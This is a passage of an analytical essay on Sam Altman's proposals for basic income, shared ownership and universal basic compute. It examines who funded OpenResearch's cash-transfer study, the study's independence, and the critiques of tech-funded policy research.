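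This is a much smaller plan than the American Equity Fund. At 2.5 percent a year, the 2021 tax would take almost as much of OpenAI in two years as the 2026 proposal would ever take, and it would continue after that. After 28 years it would have transferred about half of the company to other owners, the share Altman refused when Sanders asked for it all at once. The earlier plan also covered land and every large company. That matters if the biggest profits from AI go to the businesses that use it rather than the laboratories that build it. In 2021 Altman expected companies that use AI to be a main source of wealth.

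$42.6 billion divided among the 250 million adults in Altman's essay comes to $170 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value a year, each adult would get about $7. The fund would need $75 trillion to pay each adult the cash study's $12,000 a year at the same rate. Stakes of 5 percent would be worth that much only if the contributing companies were worth $1,500 trillion, or thirty times what Altman said all American companies were worth in 2021. The shares could rise enormously if AI does what he expects, but it would be a long time before anyone could live on the dividend.

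### Who carries the risk, and who can pay the rent

A fixed cash payment puts the risk on the government, which has to find the money even in bad years. Shares move that risk to the recipient, or to a public fund that has less to pay out when prices fall. A Fortune analysis (2026) of proposals for a sovereign wealth fund raises questions such as what happens if AI companies turn out to be unprofitable, and how the government would earn income from companies that need so much cash themselves.

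A good argument for accepting this risk is that shares work as insurance against displacement. They pay most in the future Altman fears, if AI takes people's jobs and makes companies much more valuable. They are poor insurance against an ordinary recession, when jobs and share prices fall together. They also fail if competition makes AI so cheap that customers get most of the benefit, rather than the companies people own. Workers could then lose their wages without gaining much from their shares, though they would pay lower prices.

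A more basic weakness of compute as income is that landlords won't accept it, so a tenant would have to sell it first. At the GovAI seminar, Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every two years. If so, a fixed amount of compute that sells for $1,000 a month today would sell for $500 in two years and about $31 in ten. A fixed percentage of the world's capacity would hold its value better, because the amount of compute behind it would grow as the price fell. Altman's word "slice" could mean either, and the choice would matter a great deal to a recipient with rent to pay.

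Cash lets people decide what to buy but gives them no say in how companies behave. Compute lets them decide what to use AI for, but its owners still decide what to build. Shares can carry votes, depending on the arrangement. Sanders wanted half of each company so that the public would have decision-making power, and his office said Altman did not commit to it. In an Alaska-style fund with a 5 percent stake, managers would hold the shares and citizens would receive the dividends. Their ownership would be less direct than in Altman's 2021 essay, which proposed putting shares in people's own accounts.

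### Why he changed his mind

Altman has given three main reasons for preferring ownership. A share grows along with AI, while a fixed payment does not. People who own part of the economy will want it to succeed and will feel less resentment. He also told Thompson that when AI upsets the balance between labour and capital, society needs a way for everyone to share the gains.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a government can make a cash payment grow by tying it to GDP or company profits, without giving anyone a share. Alaska already pays its oil dividend in cash. The claim about attitudes is more interesting, but nobody has tested it on this scale. In August 2026, OpenAI announced $1 million in grants for 14 projects, described in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One will compare employee ownership, social wealth funds and other models, and another will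 study how AI changes the balance of tax revenue between wages and profits. The projects are due to report in 2027, but none will give people shares and observe what they do.

Mass unemployment was not the reason either. Cappelletti and Kim quote Altman as saying in June 2026 that AI's effect on jobs had so far "been less than many people in our field expected".

Altman also does not cite the cash study in the reported remarks from either interview, although its finding on net worth would have helped his case. The study is unlikely to have prompted these ideas, because he proposed making everyone an owner in 2021 and suggested universal basic compute in May 2024, two months before the researchers published their first results on work. He sat on OpenResearch's board and may have known something about the results earlier, but he has not said so.

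## Does technology money turn basic income research into a policy agenda?

Altman founded the lab that ran the cash study, sits on its board and runs a company whose products may displace workers. Technology founders and OpenAI appear to have supplied about three-quarters of the money. The results did little to support basic income, so the funders do not seem to have determined the findings. But by paying for the study, they helped decide which remedy for automation got a large trial.

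### Who paid for the study

Published accounts of the budget differ. The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman’s basic income study* reports that Altman put up $14 million and raised another $46 million, for a total of $60 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent, and helping others* also lists $14 million from Altman, plus $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. It puts the total distributed at $45 million. *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024), published by the University of Toronto, where Vivalt works as an economist, attributes $24 million of almost $40 million in payments to OpenAI, through OpenResearch.

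Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Three years of payments should have cost $39.6 million, with $36 million for the recipients and $3.6 million for the control group. The $60 million presumably also covers staff, interviews and surveys.

Baggott's $24 million makes sense if it combines Altman's $14 million with about $10 million from OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reports that OpenResearch received more than $20 million from the two together. Another $10 million would also close the gap in The Decoder's figures, where the named donors account for only $35.5 million of the $45 million. The likeliest breakdown is therefore:

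| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $14 million | Press reports |
| OpenAI's nonprofit arm | about $10 million | Inferred from Baggott's total |
| Jack Dorsey | $15 million | The Decoder |
| Sid Sijbrandij | $6.5 million | The Decoder |
| Other donors and grants | about $14.5 million | Remainder of $60 million |

Tax returns roughly support the $60 million figure, although the public versions leave out donors' names. Much of the money went through a second nonprofit, UBI Charitable, whose president, Chris Clark, is also OpenResearch's chief operating officer. According to Civic Intelligence's *Ubi Charitable Inc*, which reproduces the nonprofit's returns, UBI Charitable made its first grants to CitySquare in Dallas and Heartland Alliance in Chicago, and had spent $34.5 million by the end of 2023. UBI Charitable and OpenResearch together received about $47.8 million in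 gifts from 2020 to 2023. OpenResearch had also borrowed $14.1 million from a board member, which brings the total to about $62 million.

The loan appears in OpenResearch's 2023 tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Open Research Lab Inc*. The return doesn't name the lender, but the lab had only three directors and the amount matches what the press reported for Altman. If he was the lender, his $14 million began as a loan, not a gift. Some of it probably paid for other projects, because the lab already had $9.5 million in liabilities at the end of 2017, when it employed a group of well-paid computing researchers.

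ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc* shows the lab's liabilities falling from $15 million to $32,000 in 2024, while contributions rose to $18.2 million and spending fell by about $1 million, to $3.8 million. Either the lender forgave the lab's loan, which would count as a contribution, or someone gave the lab enough to repay it.

OpenResearch's debt to one of its own directors matters for the study's independence. At the end of 2023, a few months before the first results came out, the debt was more than four times the lab's assets. There is no evidence that the director used it to influence the research. But it was awkward for a lab testing an idea that its founder had publicly backed, and OpenResearch classed all three directors as independent in the return that reported the debt.

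### Choosing the question

The plainest criticism is that people who profit from automation are paying for research on how to remedy its effects. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, made a similar point about OpenAI's April 2026 policy proposals, calling the company "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*). She did not think the proposals should be dismissed for this reason, but she did not want OpenAI to have the last word.

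The cash study had good safeguards. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, and university economists co-wrote the papers. According to Baggott, grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation helped fund the design, data collection and analysis. Rhodes told Onello that the team had "autonomy and flexibility". OpenResearch now offers a public dataset with three years of survey answers from the 3,000 participants, so sceptics can rerun much of the work. The researchers also published findings that a sponsor would be unlikely to want, including a fall in employment and no lasting gain in health.

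Another technology-funded research project also reached unwelcome conclusions. In *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, Martinelli (2019) reported on work at the University of Bath funded by an unrestricted gift from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. He judged the evidence on automation and jobs "highly ambiguous". His team simulated basic income schemes across the European Union and found that a payment large enough to meet basic needs was "practically unfeasible under current circumstances". If governments kept existing benefits, the taxes would be unaffordable, and if they scrapped those benefits, many poor households would lose money.

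These safeguards protect the findings but do little about the choice of research question. The Bath project aimed to assess basic income "in light of automation", so it paired the problem with one remedy from the start. The cash study compared $1,000 a month with $50 a month, and no group received a wage subsidy or $1,000 worth of childcare or training. Vivalt told Baggott that a more targeted programme might give "more bang for the buck" if the aim is better health, but her trial could not measure the difference. A government deciding how to help displaced workers needs to know whether cash works better than other ways of spending the same money, and a $60 million trial that compares cash with very little cash can't answer that question.

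OpenResearch, the small lab that tested basic income as a remedy for automation, has also helped estimate the size of the problem. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, noted in 2023 that the lab's researchers had helped write an OpenAI paper on how language models might affect jobs. The paper estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half. In its 2023 return, OpenResearch reported that it had provided a research service on the economic effects of AI, but it did not name the client. The paper did not promote basic income, and The Walrus cited it as evidence that people will probably go on working and that a basic income may be unnecessary.

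Private money can still do some good here, and it would be wasteful to discard careful results because of who paid for them. It would be better for public bodies and other funders to test the alternatives with equal care. This is becoming more urgent as company money grows. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation commits at least $1 billion over a year to a group of causes that includes jobs and economic impact. If even a tenth of that went to research on jobs, it would exceed the cash study's whole budget.

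### Cash without ownership

Some critics worry more about the society the research prepares for than about bias in the research. In *Something to Look Forward To?*, a 2018 London Review of Books blog post that discusses Y Combinator's pilot, O'Brien argues that Silicon Valley favours "simplified welfare solutions controlled by private interests" for a future where most people are unemployed and a few own the robots.

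O'Brien contrasts this with older plans. In 1943 Juliet Rhys-Williams, who sat on the committee that designed Britain's postwar welfare state, proposed a subsistence income for everyone who agreed to work, assuming there would be jobs. Workers whose labour is needed can bargain by threatening to withhold it, but people who live on a payment funded by automated companies can't, and would have to rely on their votes.

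The Walrus calls Altman's basic income "a solution in search of a problem". It argues that the proposal assumes a few large companies will dominate the economy, and makes other futures harder to imagine. Mureithi, who supports a basic income, warned in November 2026 that companies could use payments to win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays concentrated. Neither source shows that cash has had this effect. The warning is a political prediction, and the cash study did not measure whether recipients became more tolerant of automation or of the companies behind it.

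Altman has a good reply to part of this criticism, because his 2021 essay did address ownership. It proposed taxing companies and land and giving every adult shares. The Walrus still objected that citizens would be "merely shareholders" in the wealth of giant companies. A small shareholder has little say over whom a company employs or what it builds.

There is little sign that Altman or OpenAI campaigned for the 2021 tax. OpenAI's public wealth fund had no funding formula, and Altman's talks with politicians were about a voluntary 5 percent stake, which is very different from a tax.

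Meanwhile, Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested redirecting that money and lobbying skill towards the policies in OpenAI's paper. That would be a fair test of how much the company wants them, since firms usually lobby against paying more tax.

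### Depending on a forecast

Altman's argument makes help for poor people depend on a prediction that technology will eliminate jobs. If the job losses don't come, politicians may conclude that a basic income is no longer justified, even though people would still be living in poverty.

Ten years after Altman's first post, the forecast has mostly not come true. In June 2026 he said that AI had affected jobs less than many people in his field had expected. Mureithi's November 30 article still describes lost purchasing power as something that would follow *if* automation weakened the link between work and income. This doesn't rule out large losses later, but in 2026 there was no mass unemployment to justify a policy that depends on it.

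Another possible test is labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners. It could fall while employment holds up if AI raises profits faster than pay, but it also falls for other reasons. Martinelli lists globalisation, the growth of finance, permissive government policy and the rise of "superstar" firms that dominate their markets. Economists were already debating a long decline when he wrote in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. A low share today is therefore weak evidence about AI unless pay has fallen further behind in the industries and occupations that use AI most. Estimates of how many tasks AI could affect are also inconclusive, since a worker whose tasks change may keep her job and even become more productive in it.

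Tying basic income to automation may not win over even the workers most at risk. Martinelli's team found that people in insecure work were more likely to support a basic income, but workers in routine occupations generally were not. Support was highest among well-educated people in insecure jobs. Martinelli thought this could help the policy politically if AI also disrupted skilled office work. For now, the findings suggest that advocates would do better to talk about insecurity, which many people already experience, than about automation.

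The best defence of Altman's approach is that societies should prepare for serious risks before they are certain. A three-year trial takes far longer than three years to plan, run and analyse, as this one did. The forecast also attracted donors who might not have paid for a study of poverty.

Chris Hughes, the guaranteed income campaigner, suggested to Ludden that payments could start automatically when rising unemployment signals a recession. Nobody would have to agree in advance about how AI will affect jobs. The trigger would need careful design, though, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't change when someone takes a worse-paid job. If AI mainly pushed down wages, Hughes's payments might never start.

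### Accountability

Critics of OpenAI's April 2026 proposals questioned more than its neutrality. Leicht wrote that the ideas would not become policy without huge political effort, so publishing them amounted to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The company could look responsible while avoiding binding rules. OpenAI had called the paper "a starting point for discussion" and invited others to challenge it or choose among its ideas through the democratic process.

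That answer is reasonable for a discussion paper, but less so when the company's leaders are active in politics. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that the document was a real improvement, with good ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he noted that Leading the Future was working against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Leading the Future is legally separate from OpenAI, but Brockman's donations make it hard to treat the two as unconnected.

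It would be unfair to hold Rhodes and her colleagues responsible for any of this. "We aren't a policy or advocacy organization", she told Onello, adding that they had wanted to understand what cash does on a larger scale. OpenResearch's tax return fits that description, listing no lobbying or campaign activity in 2023. The lab says it aims to "inform policy", but publishing evidence for policymakers is different from campaigning for a result.

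UBI Charitable is closer to an advocate. Its stated mission, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, is "offsetting the societal impacts of technological advances" and sharing the benefits more equitably, which is close to Altman's original argument. The charity financed the trial's payments and was founded on this idea, but the researchers' design paper justified the trial without mentioning automation. Both justifications can be sincere, but they allow one audience to see the project as poverty research and another to see it as preparation for AI.

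An organisation can avoid advocacy and still be unaccountable. Rhodes said the team was committed to bringing participants' voices to policymakers, but Altman, Clark and Patrick Scaglia governed the lab. American nonprofits must state on their tax returns whether they let the public see their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policies and accounts. OpenResearch answered that it made nothing available beyond what the law requires. UBI Charitable offered its documents on request in 2020, but by 2024 it gave the same answer as OpenResearch. OpenResearch shares its survey data openly, and it could easily publish a list of its donors and the terms of a director's loan as well.

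### How people have used the results

Both sides of the basic income debate can cite the study. Ludden notes that, on the question of long-term prospects, its report states, "Our results provide support for both sides." Opponents point to the fall in work, while supporters point to spending on basic needs, help for relatives and the freedom to turn down a bad job.

The trial's results can do little to settle the disagreement between Gerena (2024) and Michael Strain, which is more about the value of paid work than about the trial. Gerena runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programmes. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, he accepts that recipients worked less and had more leisure, but argues that poor people deserve time with their children and should not need two jobs. Strain accepts that the effect on work has been limited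 so far, but worries that a permanent programme would speed up a long decline in employment among some groups.

Gerena also rejected OpenResearch's call for more studies because he thought the evidence already justified immediate investment in cash and services. His criticism counts against the theory that the lab was producing propaganda for basic income, since he was a committed supporter of the policy and was annoyed that the lab's recommendations did not go further.

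The study's effect on law and policy is harder to find. Ludden reported in 2024 that interest had shifted from payments for everyone to smaller programmes for people on low incomes, and that some states had banned such programmes. The shift began before the results came out. UBI Charitable made no grants in 2024 and reported that it had reviewed the research "to inform future programs and activities". Some of the study's influence may come much later. Rhodes told Onello that the team has permission to follow participants for another 20 years, which would let it see how their children do at school.

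OpenResearch has moved closer to Altman's newer interests. Alongside RISE, a study of cash and economic stability in rural communities, it is starting research on whether access to AI tools, combined with education, can reduce inequality and help more people share in the gains from AI. This resembles universal basic compute, though OpenResearch doesn't use that term.

The conflict of interest would be greater here than in the cash study because OpenAI sells access to AI. A finding that everyone should have such access could directly benefit the company, which the lab's founder runs. OpenResearch could address much of this conflict through the study's design. It could give some participants AI tools and training, give others the same value in cash, and publish the comparison whichever group did better. It could also use tools from several companies and get funding from sources other than OpenAI.
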